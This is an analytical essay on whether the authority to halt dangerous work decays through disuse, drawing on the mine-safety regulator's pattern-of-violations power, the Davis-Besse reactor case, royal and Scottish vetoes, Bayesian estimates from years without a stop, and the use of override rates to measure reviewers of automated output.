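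Many people may be reducing a safety margin at once. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking had each made savings that suited their own part of the business. None of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had used up. Rasmussen concluded that an ordinary variation in someone's behavior could then set off the accident, and that if it had not, something else would have later.

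Rasmussen also explained why backup protections tend to decay in such a system. A plant with several layers of defence can lose one without any visible effect, because the others still hold. Halt authority is such a defence, since nothing happens on the day operators become unwilling to use it. Safety campaigns can counter the pressure for efficiency, but in his view they work only while they last.

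These theories make different predictions about two plants under equal commercial pressure, one that had good reasons to shut down in the past five years and did, and one that had none. Freudenburg would expect the second plant to be less prepared for the next emergency. If Rasmussen's pressures were the whole explanation, the two should be about equally prepared, unless the shutdowns had taught the first plant's staff where the boundary lies. In most of the famous cases, halt authority weakened while production targets rose, so they are not good evidence for either theory over the other.

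### When people have used the power and regretted it

Operators may also stop using their authority because of what happened when they used it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety published such a case in 2018, and H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, reproduces it. The plant's written procedures let operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. Their training covered this clearly, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had understood it.

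A chemical reaction at a plant ran out of control, and temperature and pressure rose rapidly. The control room operator did not shut the process down. The plant released a large amount of flammable material, which exploded, injuring people and causing major damage. The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision, because after earlier shutdowns, investigators had often second-guessed the person who ordered them.

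The old investigation reports supported this. They described other ways operators could have controlled the process without shutting it down. Some suggested disciplinary action, although the company never took any. The investigators may have been right about the alternatives, but they had time to look for them, while an operator facing a rising temperature can't know whether a less drastic remedy exists.

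*B* had risen because people used the power, which is the opposite of what the disuse theory requires. These operators had precedents to cite, but the precedents discouraged them from using the power again. Written criticism was enough to raise *B*, even without punishment.

If disuse makes operators reluctant to shut down, almost any shutdown would help keep them willing to use their authority, but if criticism is the cause, more shutdowns would make them more reluctant until investigators changed how they wrote about them. A company could test which is the cause by comparing sites that shut down equally rarely but treated the last person to do so differently. If disuse alone mattered, operators at both kinds of site should be equally reluctant.

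The case is a short teaching example about an unnamed plant, and an operator who has just failed to prevent an explosion has reason to blame someone else. It shows that criticism can make operators reluctant to shut a plant down even without a period of disuse, but not how often this happens. Criticism can also lead to disuse. If it stops operators from shutting the plant down, then ten years later most of those who remember the criticism may have left, and their successors will know only that nobody shuts the plant down.

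### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

The main theories of drift grew out of studies of disasters, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias. An investigator who knows how events ended can pick out the decisions that led there and call the sequence drift. Other organisations may have made similar decisions without an accident, and nobody investigates them.

Rasmussen's own work strengthens the objection. He argued that people almost never follow rules to the letter, because the rules can't anticipate everything that comes up at work. This is why civil servants can stage a strike by following their instructions exactly. After an accident, investigators will always find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. Finding broken rules at a plant that exploded therefore means little unless we know how common they are at plants that didn't explode.

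Barkett and colleagues largely accept this. They chose the *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. But that review covered research applying the idea of normalized deviance, so it can't show how many organisations drift and recover, or never drift at all.

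One reply is that some of the evidence predates the accidents. Two years before the fire at its Richmond refinery, Chevron recorded employees' growing reluctance to stop work there. In Alaska, the emergency drills held before the *Valdez* spill went badly, and some were nearly disasters themselves. Hindsight may influence which of these records people now consider important, but it did not influence the employees' answers or how the drills went.

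A better reply would predict drift before anything goes wrong. Barkett and colleagues believe that the companies developing advanced AI are drifting, and they propose to test this by examining successive versions of the companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, whereas the policies should become more permissive after moves by competitors if the companies are normalizing deviance. The researchers do not carry out this test, and they concede that policy revisions and the resignations of safety researchers so far fit either interpretation.

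Even a positive result would show the effects of competition, not of disuse. To detect disuse, a researcher could record how much evidence managers demanded each time someone proposed a stop, and how much they demanded before letting work continue. If the evidence needed to stop work grew during quiet periods while production targets stayed the same, the change would be hard to dismiss as hindsight.

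### Does disuse cost 9% a year?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts a number on the damage. The paper imagines governments that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It models *C*, an institution's capacity to challenge and change what the AI recommends (not the cost of a shutdown, as above), with the equation

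*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*).

*D* is the share of decisions that people have delegated, and *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Disuse alone removes 9% of the remaining capacity each year, so an institution would lose half of it in a little over seven years. If it had also delegated every decision, it would lose 17% a year, and half in less than four years.

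The sources do not support the 9%. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) for the claim that complex skills decline by 10 to 20% a month without practice. That paper is about short-term memory, and it argues that the passage of time is not the main reason people forget. Sahoo also cites *Does top management team diversity promote or hamper foreign expansion?* (Barkema and Shvyrkov, 2007) for a loss of 10 to 15% a year when experienced managers leave. That paper is about how the make-up of management teams affects companies' entry into new regions.

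Sahoo's arithmetic is also inconsistent. A skill that declined by 10 to 20% a month would lose 72 to 93% in a year. Sahoo gives a similar yearly range at one point and calls 9% conservative by comparison, but elsewhere derives 8 to 12% a year from the same monthly figures. The only cited range that concerns disuse and is close to 9% is an 8 to 12% yearly loss of institutional memory, which Sahoo attributes to Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Even if that attribution is right, institutional memory of a company's procedures is different from its staff's ability to overrule a machine.

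Sahoo also tries yearly losses from disuse of 2% and 15%, which would leave an institution with 82% and 20% of its capacity after ten unused years, before any loss from delegation. The equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise, however much people practise. Sahoo treats it as reassuring that capacity passes a point of no return in every scenario, after 8 to 50 years, but the permanence of the loss is an assumption built into the equation.

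As a check against history, the paper reports that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. This is a 39% fall, or just under 3% a year, whereas a loss of 9% a year would have produced an 80% fall. The paper also says these sums were 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. A smaller budget may also reflect changed priorities, and doesn't show that officials lost an ability by not using it.

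Researchers have tried to measure forgetting more directly by comparing the productivity of American shipyards in the Second World War with how much they had recently built. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, gives an early estimate that the yards lost 15 to 25% of their knowledge a month, and a later estimate of 3 to 6%. Thompson (2007), using the original records and allowing for changes in what the yards were building, found much less forgetting than earlier studies had and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

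Estimates for a single industry thus range from zero to more than 90% a year, which would include almost any figure Sahoo might have chosen. They also measure how efficiently people built ships, which is at best a guide to practice loss, not to people's willingness to stop the work.

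## What happened when regulators left their power to close a site unused?

Government agencies leave better records of unused powers than shipyards or factories do, because they publish their rules and auditors can count their orders. The American mine-safety agency had a power for 32 years without once using it successfully. The country's nuclear regulators drafted an order to shut down a reactor but never issued it. About three months later, they learned that acid had eaten a hole six inches deep in the reactor's lid.

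### A power that waited 13 years for its rules

A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can clear the area, but the operator may fix that hazard and let another develop. To deal with repeat offenders, Congress used the Mine Act of 1977 to let the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) notify an operator that its mine has a "pattern of violations". If an inspector then finds another serious violation within 90 days, the operator must withdraw miners from the affected area until it has fixed the problem, and each later serious violation has the same result. The mine remains subject to this rule until an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations.

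The Act left the government to define a pattern of violations. According to *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, MSHA proposed a definition in 1980, withdrew it in 1985 and did not adopt a final rule until 1990. The rule added two limits that the Act did not require. MSHA would count only final citations, which operators could no longer contest, and it would warn operators of a "potential" pattern and give them time to improve.

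Before MSHA adopted the rule, some commenters warned that operators would contest every serious citation. MSHA answered that operators deserved clear notice of which citations counted, because the penalty was so severe. Twenty years later, the commission that hears these disputes had a backlog of more than 16,000 cases. The Center for Effective Government's *A Long Road for Mine Safety Enforcement Reform* reported that operators often stayed off the list by contesting citations.

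From 1990 to 2007, MSHA's district offices were supposed to screen every mine once a year, but they never put one on pattern status. Most district managers told the auditors that they had kept files on the screening but that their offices had since destroyed them. In 2002, headquarters sent some districts a memo listing mines that might qualify. Some managers later remembered the memo but had no record of acting on it.

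MSHA had never used the power, so the lost files and half-remembered memo are not signs of decline from an earlier period of vigorous enforcement.

### Eighty-nine mines and no closures

After fatal accidents at three mines in early 2006, MSHA tried again. Three officials, including the head of the agency, designed a scoring model to replace the districts' judgement. They tried different criteria until they had a list of mines they thought MSHA could defend against operators' objections. Between June 2007 and September 2009, MSHA ran the model five times and identified 89 mines.

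| What happened | Mines |
|---|---|
| MSHA dropped the mine to limit its own workload | 10 |
| MSHA dropped the mine for another reason, such as closure or recent improvement | 11 |
| MSHA warned the operator, and the district manager did not recommend a pattern notice | 59 |
| The district manager recommended a notice, but MSHA did not enforce one | 9 |

Six of the last nine cases failed because government lawyers or the review commission changed the citations they relied on. The lawyers expected operators to sue, so they examined each citation beforehand and sometimes advised MSHA to downgrade it. In the other three cases, MSHA gave a new owner more time or accepted evidence such as better training. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but dropped it when the commission modified the citations.

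The ten mines in the first row show the effect of scarce resources. Monitoring a warned mine took so much time that in one round managers limited warnings to one mine per field office and three per district. When the auditors objected, MSHA checked the ten mines and reported that eight had since reduced their rate of serious violations and two had got worse.

District managers were evidently willing to use the pattern power by then, since they recommended it nine times in about two years. MSHA had not become timid in general either, since inspectors had taken strong measures against these same mines while the pattern power went unused. To appear on the list, a mine needed at least two of the stricter enforcement actions, a category that includes orders to withdraw miners.

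### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Eight days later, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) discovered that an error in its computer program had left Upper Big Branch off the most recent list of mines to warn. ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk* noted that the program should have led MSHA to warn the operator months before the explosion.

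Without the computer error, MSHA would have warned the operator, which might have led it to make the mine safer. But MSHA probably still would not have closed the mine, because the procedure was weak. To avoid closure, the operator would have had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average for similar mines, and even operators who failed this test had so far avoided closure under the procedure.

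The auditors found further errors in the program. When they ran a corrected version on data from May 2010, it listed five coal mines that MSHA's version missed and left out one that MSHA's version included. MSHA had relied on its version for almost three years. The errors may have gone unnoticed partly because operators had little reason to challenge a list that never led to a closure.

MSHA was also slow to learn about conditions underground. Operators must spread powdered limestone, called rock dust, to keep coal dust from exploding. An inspector took samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March, but the laboratory first used them to try out a portable meter and did not finish testing them until 7 April, two days after the explosion. MSHA then cited the mine for a serious violation. According to Courthouse News, MSHA later concluded that flagrant safety violations had contributed to a coal-dust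 explosion.

### The first successful uses

In its reply to the auditors, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (2010) called the old process "fundamentally flawed" and said it would not use it again. In April 2011, it put two mines on pattern status, one in Kentucky and one in West Virginia. These were its first successful uses of the power, more than 33 years after Congress created it. The agency did not remove the two limits in its rule until 2013.

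The old rule made the power hard to use but not impossible, since MSHA used it twice while the rule was still in force. By 2011, MSHA was under more pressure after 29 deaths, and its leaders gave the power a higher priority. The auditors had blamed a lack of leadership under several administrations for letting a dispute between industry and unions stall the rulemaking. Bad design and low priority best explain the long disuse, while scarce resources and legal caution stopped particular cases. None of these explanations requires the power to have weakened through disuse.

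### The reactor that stayed open

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, had used its power to shut down reactors. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, says it closed five plants in 1979 because an error in design software had understated the force of an earthquake on their pipe supports. In March 1987, the NRC ordered a reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down within 36 hours. Its *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) shows that the order came only a week after the first report of operators sleeping in the control room.

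Congress's audit office, the GAO, nevertheless thought the NRC was inconsistent in using its power to close plants. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), over 25 years the NRC had ordered five operating plants to close but had let others with similar problems keep running. The NRC had no guidelines for deciding when to shut a plant, and its commissioners could not agree on what counted as undue risk.

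One of GAO's examples was Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC had recommended that Davis-Besse install another emergency pump. The owner took five years to agree and still had not installed the pump in June 1985, when equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled much of the system that supplied water to the steam generators. The NRC admitted that it had waited too long.

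The NRC faced a harder decision over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2001. Operators of similar reactors had found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. A crack all the way around a nozzle could make it shoot out of the vessel's lid, letting cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

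The NRC's Inspector General later investigated and reported that all six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles (his report is attached to an engineer's email, Arora's *Davis-Besse*, 2013). In November, the NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order, and its managers and lawyers approved the draft. A senior manager then telephoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and assign someone to help start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

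The staff voted twice on the offer. In the first vote, three people still wanted to issue the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC dropped the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long (2003), a risk analyst and one of the three, objected to descriptions of the decision as unanimous. He wrote that the first vote had set managers, who were in the majority, against technical reviewers. He had agreed that a nozzle would probably hold, but not that there was no significant safety concern.

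FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February and on 7 March found a pineapple-sized cavity in its lid. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked from cracked nozzles and eaten through the carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held the water in. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

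### How much proof did a shutdown need?

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted a standard of "absolute proof" before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He said that the NRC would have needed to know of a leak only if it had accused FirstEnergy of breaching its licence. The staff had drafted the shutdown order on the broader ground that they lacked reasonable assurance of public safety. Meserve said that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify the delay.

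He also accused the Inspector General of hindsight. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when it decided, and the cracks turned out to be no worse than the staff had predicted. He is right that the cavity is not evidence that the staff misjudged the cracks, but they also had to decide whether they knew enough to let an uninspected reactor keep running.

GAO described the NRC's position as a "Catch-22" because the agency wanted proof of a leak but could get it only by shutting the plant down to look. Long argued that the NRC could order an inspection based on what it already knew about similar plants, without proving that this one was leaking, because the purpose of such an order is to get information.

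The staff's own risk estimate did not clearly support waiting either. They put the chance of a nozzle failure that drained cooling water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor's core at about 1 in 370. The combined risk was therefore

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 a year.

The NRC would generally refuse to change a plant's licence if the change added a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and this estimate is more than five times that. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher because the estimate ignored corrosion. NRC officials answered that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted greater added risk at other plants.

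Long pointed out that the risk had begun before 1 January. If the staff had counted it from August, when they asked for inspections, the same method would not have justified waiting even until 31 December. He also inferred that the NRC tolerated a total risk of core damage of at least 1 in 10,000 a year. If two of the country's 69 reactors of this general type lost a nozzle every year, the average added risk would be 2/69 × 1/370, or about 1 in 12,800, which is below that level. Yet the NRC's regulations required an "extremely low" probability of such a failure.

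The burden of proof also shifted from the owners to the staff during the discussions. In August, owners had to show why they could safely miss the deadline. By late November, assistants to the commissioners were asking the staff why Davis-Besse would be less safe in early January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date partly for the scarcity of inspection equipment, though almost any deadline would fail the same test. As before the *Challenger* launch, stopping now needed more justification than continuing, but this shift took less than four months and did not follow a long period in which the power to stop went unused.

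The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve denied this, and GAO found no records that could settle the question. The NRC had, however, made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its official goals.

### Had the NRC's power decayed?

The earlier shutdowns offer some support for decay. In 1979, the NRC closed five plants over a software error in a calculation, before an earthquake had damaged anything. In 2001, it would not close Davis-Besse even though all six similar reactors had cracked nozzles. But the NRC had more direct evidence in the earlier cases. It knew that the software error affected those five plants, and it had reports of operators sleeping at Peach Bottom, whereas it had to infer the cracks at Davis-Besse from those found at other plants.

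Bad design and legal caution explain the hesitation better. The NRC lacked guidelines for shutdowns even when it was using the power, since GAO recommended them in 1987, only months after the NRC had closed Peach Bottom. GAO repeated the recommendation in 2004, and the NRC rejected it. The power also wasn't entirely nominal in 2001, because the prospect of an order got FirstEnergy to shut down its reactor six weeks earlier than planned. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, says in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002) that the same threat persuaded another owner to inspect two reactors before the deadline.

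The NRC's ability to notice danger is more likely to have decayed. Its inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen acid deposits on the lid but did not recognise what they meant. According to GAO, the NRC cut its inspection hours by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. In 1999, it closed an office of about 33 staff that studied operating experience across the industry. It also inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. This resembles Freudenburg's atrophy of vigilance, but the NRC closed the office to save money and effort, and the office had never identified boric acid as a major problem. The corrosion had probably gone on for several years, so recognising the deposits could have revealed it much earlier than a shutdown in December would have.

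### What a revival implies

MSHA first used its power successfully in 2011, about a year after the Upper Big Branch disaster. The legal authority still existed, and new leaders used it. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that a power is lost if it goes unused for long enough. The attempt that began in 2007 also suggests that district managers, at least, can quickly become willing to act again, even when the rest of the agency isn't ready.

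A weaker version of the claim that unused authority becomes nominal still holds. MSHA's power stopped no dangerous mines during the decades when nobody insisted on using it, and staff who wanted to revive it had few records and no successful case to copy. Both attempts to revive it followed fatal accidents. Without such an accident, an agency might have left its power unused indefinitely, and auditors would have had less reason to investigate.

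MSHA could revive its power by changing its leaders, its priorities and eventually its rules. An individual who had lost the skill to recognise danger would find recovery harder, because a new policy that lets her act doesn't restore her judgement. MSHA's history also suggests that regulators with new powers, such as the European Commission's over AI models, should decide early what evidence would justify using them. MSHA took 13 years to decide this, and its answer made the power harder to use for another two decades.

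## Can a power that is never used still be working?

Before 2011, mine operators had little reason to fear a power that MSHA had never managed to use. But when people expect the holder of a power to use it, they may correct a problem before the holder has to act. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If he was right, a lack of recorded uses would not be a sign of decay, because the power could be working well.

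### Threats that leave no record

In 1980, the British government prepared to advise the Queen to refuse assent to a bill from the Australian state of New South Wales. The state government let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal. The threat of refusal stopped the bill, but a count of refusals would not include this case. Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, takes the case from the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey.

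Other threats are made in private. Twomey (2020), in *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*, cites a disclosure by Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister of Australia. While his government was temporarily in a minority, the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, warned him not to expect agreement if he asked to suspend Parliament. Twomey notes that such warnings rarely become public, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

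Deterrence depends on what people expect the holder of a power to do, which may differ from what she would actually do. If she has lost the will to stop the work but nobody has noticed, she may still deter people until someone defies her. Her readiness to act deters no one if everyone thinks she won't. Good behaviour by the people she oversees is therefore weak evidence that she would use her power.

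Threats also influence only people's decisions. A manager who expects an inspector to close his mine may repair the ventilation, but a pipe corrodes at the same rate whoever has the authority to shut down the plant. Deterrence could therefore better explain why a regulator seldom closes a site than why an operator never reacts to a leak.

The deterrent effect of a threat is easy to overestimate. Some of the mines that MSHA warned between 2007 and 2009 may have improved because their operators feared closure. But eight of the ten mines that MSHA didn't warn, in order to limit its own workload, also reduced their rate of serious violations. MSHA had selected mines with unusually bad records, and many of those would probably have looked better later anyway. A company could test for deterrence more directly by comparing days when a strict safety officer is at work with days when she is on leave.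 If supervisors start risky jobs more often when she is away, her presence was probably deterring them.

### Would a well-run site need any stops?

Good planning can also make stops rare. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at a group of contractors in Louisiana, argues that frequent stops are a sign of a larger problem in the workplace. He thinks employers shouldn't assign unsafe jobs and rely on workers to refuse them. He told SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, that stop-work authority is a last line of defence and that workers should use it sparingly.

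Eddie Greer, of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals, told Safety+Health that many deaths and injuries would disappear if workers stopped the job every time there was an issue. His position is compatible with Bertolet's, although the two seem to disagree. Bertolet wants fewer hazards, and Greer wants workers to stop for more of those that remain. The number of stops depends on both how many hazards arise and the share that lead someone to stop, so a site with nine stops a year might have had ten hazards or a hundred.

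Neither man offers data, and the RAD Group's survey gives some reason to doubt that few stops usually mean good planning. The workers surveyed let most unsafe acts pass, although Safety+Health reports that nearly all of them said their employer had a stop-work policy. Frequent stops do not always mean bad planning either, since the water-utility crews often stopped to hand a job to a better-equipped crew.

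Even the count of stops may be incomplete. In the procedure Bertolet described to SHRM, people fill in a stop-work form only if they conclude the concern was valid, although he also wants every refusal reported. A site that kept only the forms would have no record of stops that turned out to be unnecessary. Those stops are useful evidence that workers will act when they are unsure.

### What an auditor can learn from ten quiet years

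Suppose an auditor finds that nobody has used a plant's halt authority for ten years. To keep things simple, she considers two possibilities. Either the holder is ready, and would act in 90% of the situations that justify a stop, or the power is dead, and he would never act. She estimates that such situations arise at random about once a decade, or 0.1 times a year. A ready holder would then stop the plant

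0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 times

in ten years, on average. When independent events arise at a steady rate and the average is 0.9, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−0.9), or 41%. If the power is dead, the chance of seeing none is 100%.

If the auditor began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the chance that the holder is ready is now

0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 1) = 29%.

Ten years of silence should worry her a little, but they are far from proof. At this rate, it would take almost 33 years of silence to bring the chance down to 5%. The answer depends heavily on how many situations justify a stop.

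| How often a stop is justified | Chance of ten silent years if the holder is ready | Chance that he is ready after ten silent years |
|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 91% | 48% |
| Once a decade | 41% | 29% |
| Once every five years | 17% | 14% |
| Once a year | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If a stop is justified once a year on average, ten years without one make it very unlikely that the holder of the power is ready to use it. The auditor therefore needs to know how often danger arises before she can interpret a lack of stops. MSHA's own scoring model gave a rough indication, listing 89 mines in just over two years, so a shortage of dangerous mines could hardly explain why the agency went three decades without successfully using the power.

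Deterrence makes disuse weaker evidence that a power has become nominal. Suppose a stop would be justified once a year if the power were nominal, but a holder who is ready to use it deters people from creating four out of five of those situations, so he faces one only every five years. After ten years without a stop, the chance that the holder is ready is 14%, compared with 0.01% if there were no deterrence.

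The plant's accident-free record is weaker evidence than it seems that the power to order a stop still works. If each situation that justifies a stop has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the holder of that power could ignore ten of them and the plant would still have about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster.

Silence is even weaker evidence that a power has decayed. Suppose the auditor adds a third possibility, that the holder was ready to act for the first five years but never after that. At one justified stop a decade, such a holder has a 64% chance of staying silent for ten years, compared with 100% for a holder who was never ready to act. If the auditor began by thinking all three possibilities equally likely, she should now put a 20% chance on the holder having been ready throughout, 31% on decay and 49% on the holder never having been ready. To make a good case for decay, she would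 need evidence that the holder used to act.

Seeded tests are far more informative because the auditor knows that each one should have led to a stop. Suppose a ready holder would catch 90% of planted cases and one whose power has become nominal would catch none. A single miss lowers the chance that the holder is ready from 50% to 9%. If a stop were justified once a decade on average, it would take about 26 years without one to lower the chance as much. A second, independent miss lowers it to 1%.

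Tests can also make the auditor more confident that the holder is ready to use the power, which a period of non-use can't do. Even if a power that has almost lapsed would still produce a stop in one test out of ten, a single successful test would raise the auditor's estimate that the holder is ready from 50% to about 90%.

These figures hold only if a planted case is as hard to act on as a real one. The workers at the Richmond refinery would probably have passed a test that involved missing protective equipment but failed one that required shutting down a unit.

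### Two vetoes and a long silence

Some constitutional powers have gone unused for centuries. A bill passed by the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law. The monarch last refused in 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the militia in Scotland, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007). Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021) explains that the monarch still has the legal power to veto a bill, but that constitutional convention, a set of unwritten rules about how people should use such powers, restricts its use.

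The monarch's willingness to refuse assent lasted surprisingly long. Craig reports that George V came close to refusing assent to the Irish Home Rule Bill in 1914, after 206 years of disuse, but gave way when ministers advised against it.

The question returned in January 2019, when it looked as if Parliament might pass a Brexit bill against the government's wishes. Craig argued that the Queen should probably refuse assent if ministers advised her to, and he reported that most academics thought she could. Public Law for Everyone's *Can the Government veto legislation by advising the Queen* (2019) argued that such advice would subvert the constitution, because the monarch's duty to approve bills protects Parliament's right to make law. Parliament later passed two such bills, and both received assent. After three centuries without a refusal, experts no longer agreed on whether ministers had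 any role in royal assent.

A newer veto has survived long disuse better. Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets the Secretary of State for Scotland, a minister in the UK government, block a bill that the Scottish Parliament had the power to pass. SPICe Spotlight's *Scotland Act 1998 Section 35* (2023) explains that the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe the bill would conflict with international obligations, defence or national security, or would harm the operation of the law in areas still controlled by the UK Parliament. The minister has four weeks after the bill passes to block it, and must give reasons.

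Nobody used this power until 17 January 2023, when Alister Jack blocked a bill that would have made it easier for people in Scotland to change their legal gender. The Law Society of Scotland's *Scottish Secretary order on Gender Recognition Reform (Scotland) Bill* (2023) called the order "uncharted territory". The Scottish government challenged it in court, arguing among other things that such an order should be a last resort and ministers should have tried consultation first. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, traces the phrase "a matter of last resort" to a 2012 memorandum on relations between the governments. The UK Government replied that the memorandum was a political agreement with no legal force.

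The Institute for Government's *The use of Section 35 of the Scotland Act* reports that the judge, Lady Haldane, ruled in December 2023 that Jack had acted lawfully. She held that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have reached his conclusion. The Scottish government did not appeal. Roughly 24 years of disuse had made the first order controversial but had not weakened the power in law.

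Albert (2019), in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, may help explain why one veto survived disuse better than the other. He studies desuetude, the lapse of a rule through disuse, and argues that long disuse alone does not make a rule in a written constitution lapse. Politicians must also have deliberately left the rule unused and publicly rejected it, and a new unwritten rule that their successors feel bound to follow must have replaced it. He distinguishes desuetude from the dormancy of a power that was always meant for rare use, such as the Australian Governor-General's power to dismiss a government.

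Albert's main example is the Canadian federal government's power to disallow provincial laws. The government has used this power 112 times. Canada's Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that it was valid in 1938, and it was last used in 1943. Since then, Canadians have come to regard the provinces as the federal government's equals. When the federal government objects to a provincial law now, it can ask the Supreme Court for an opinion. Albert concludes that the power is unusable, although it is still in the constitution.

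Canada therefore offers what the safety cases mostly lack, a power that its holder once used often and then abandoned. But Albert argues that the power lapsed because people changed their minds about it and found a substitute. Disuse contributed but was not enough by itself. The auditor's problem also remains unsolved, because Albert records no attempt to use the power after 1943, so his view that it would fail is still a prediction.

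By Albert's criteria, section 35 was dormant, because describing a power as a last resort keeps it available. The royal veto looks closer to desuetude, since convention now opposes its use, but Albert limits that concept to written constitutions, which Britain does not have. The royal veto is also much older than section 35, so comparing them can't show that public rejection matters more than the passage of time. George V's near-refusal suggests that time alone weakens a power slowly, at least in its effect on the holder's willingness to use it.

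At a plant, the equivalent of public rejection might be managers telling operators that no competent person would ever need to shut down. Calling a shutdown a last resort would do less damage. The comparison is limited because Jack had four weeks, government lawyers and the full text of the bill, whereas an operator may have a few minutes and must recognise the danger herself. His order is evidence that an institution can remain willing to use a power after two decades without using it, but it doesn't show whether people lose the skill to use a power when they don't practise.

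### Why the override rate misleads

People who review the output of automated systems decide far more often than ministers veto bills, so their employers have something to count. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer overrides. If *b* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *h* the share of faulty outputs she catches and *f* the share of sound outputs she rejects by mistake, then

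override rate = *b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

The employer sees only how many outputs the reviewer overrides. Suppose that 10% of outputs are faulty at first, and that she catches 90% of them and never rejects a sound one. She then overrides 9% of all outputs. A year later she overrides 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000, and either of two changes could explain the drop.

| | The system improved | The reviewer stopped checking properly |
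|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share she catches | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Faulty outputs she lets through | 10 | 910 |

A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. A reviewer who mistakenly rejects 9% of a faultless system's outputs has the same override rate as the careful reviewer had at the start.

The measure gets worse if the employer turns it into a target. Suppose a company worried about rubber-stamping requires reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. If only 100 outputs in 10,000 are faulty, a reviewer who catches every one must still reject 400 sound ones to reach 500. She could also meet the target by rejecting every twentieth output without reading any of them, and would catch about five of the 100 faulty ones.

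A ceiling on overrides does the opposite damage. If the company regards overrides as delays and allows no more than 1%, a reviewer who gets 1,000 faulty outputs in a batch of 10,000 must let at least 900 of them through. A manager who took Bertolet's warning about frequent stops too literally, and penalised the sites that reported the most stops, would create such a ceiling.

The employer can tell the two histories in the table apart by having a second person check a random sample of the outputs the first reviewer accepted. In a sample of 500, the second person should find about 46 faulty outputs if the first reviewer has stopped checking properly, but probably one or none if the system has improved. This works only if the second person can still recognise a faulty output.

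## What does an overseer lose when nothing goes wrong for a long time?

An overseer needs attention, a habit of checking and skill to recognise a fault. All three can decline when nothing goes wrong, but at different speeds. Attention can fade within half an hour and recover after a short break, whereas skill fades over months or years and returns only with practice. Psychologists studied these losses in radar operators, radiologists, pilots and others long before modern AI.

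### Half an hour at a screen

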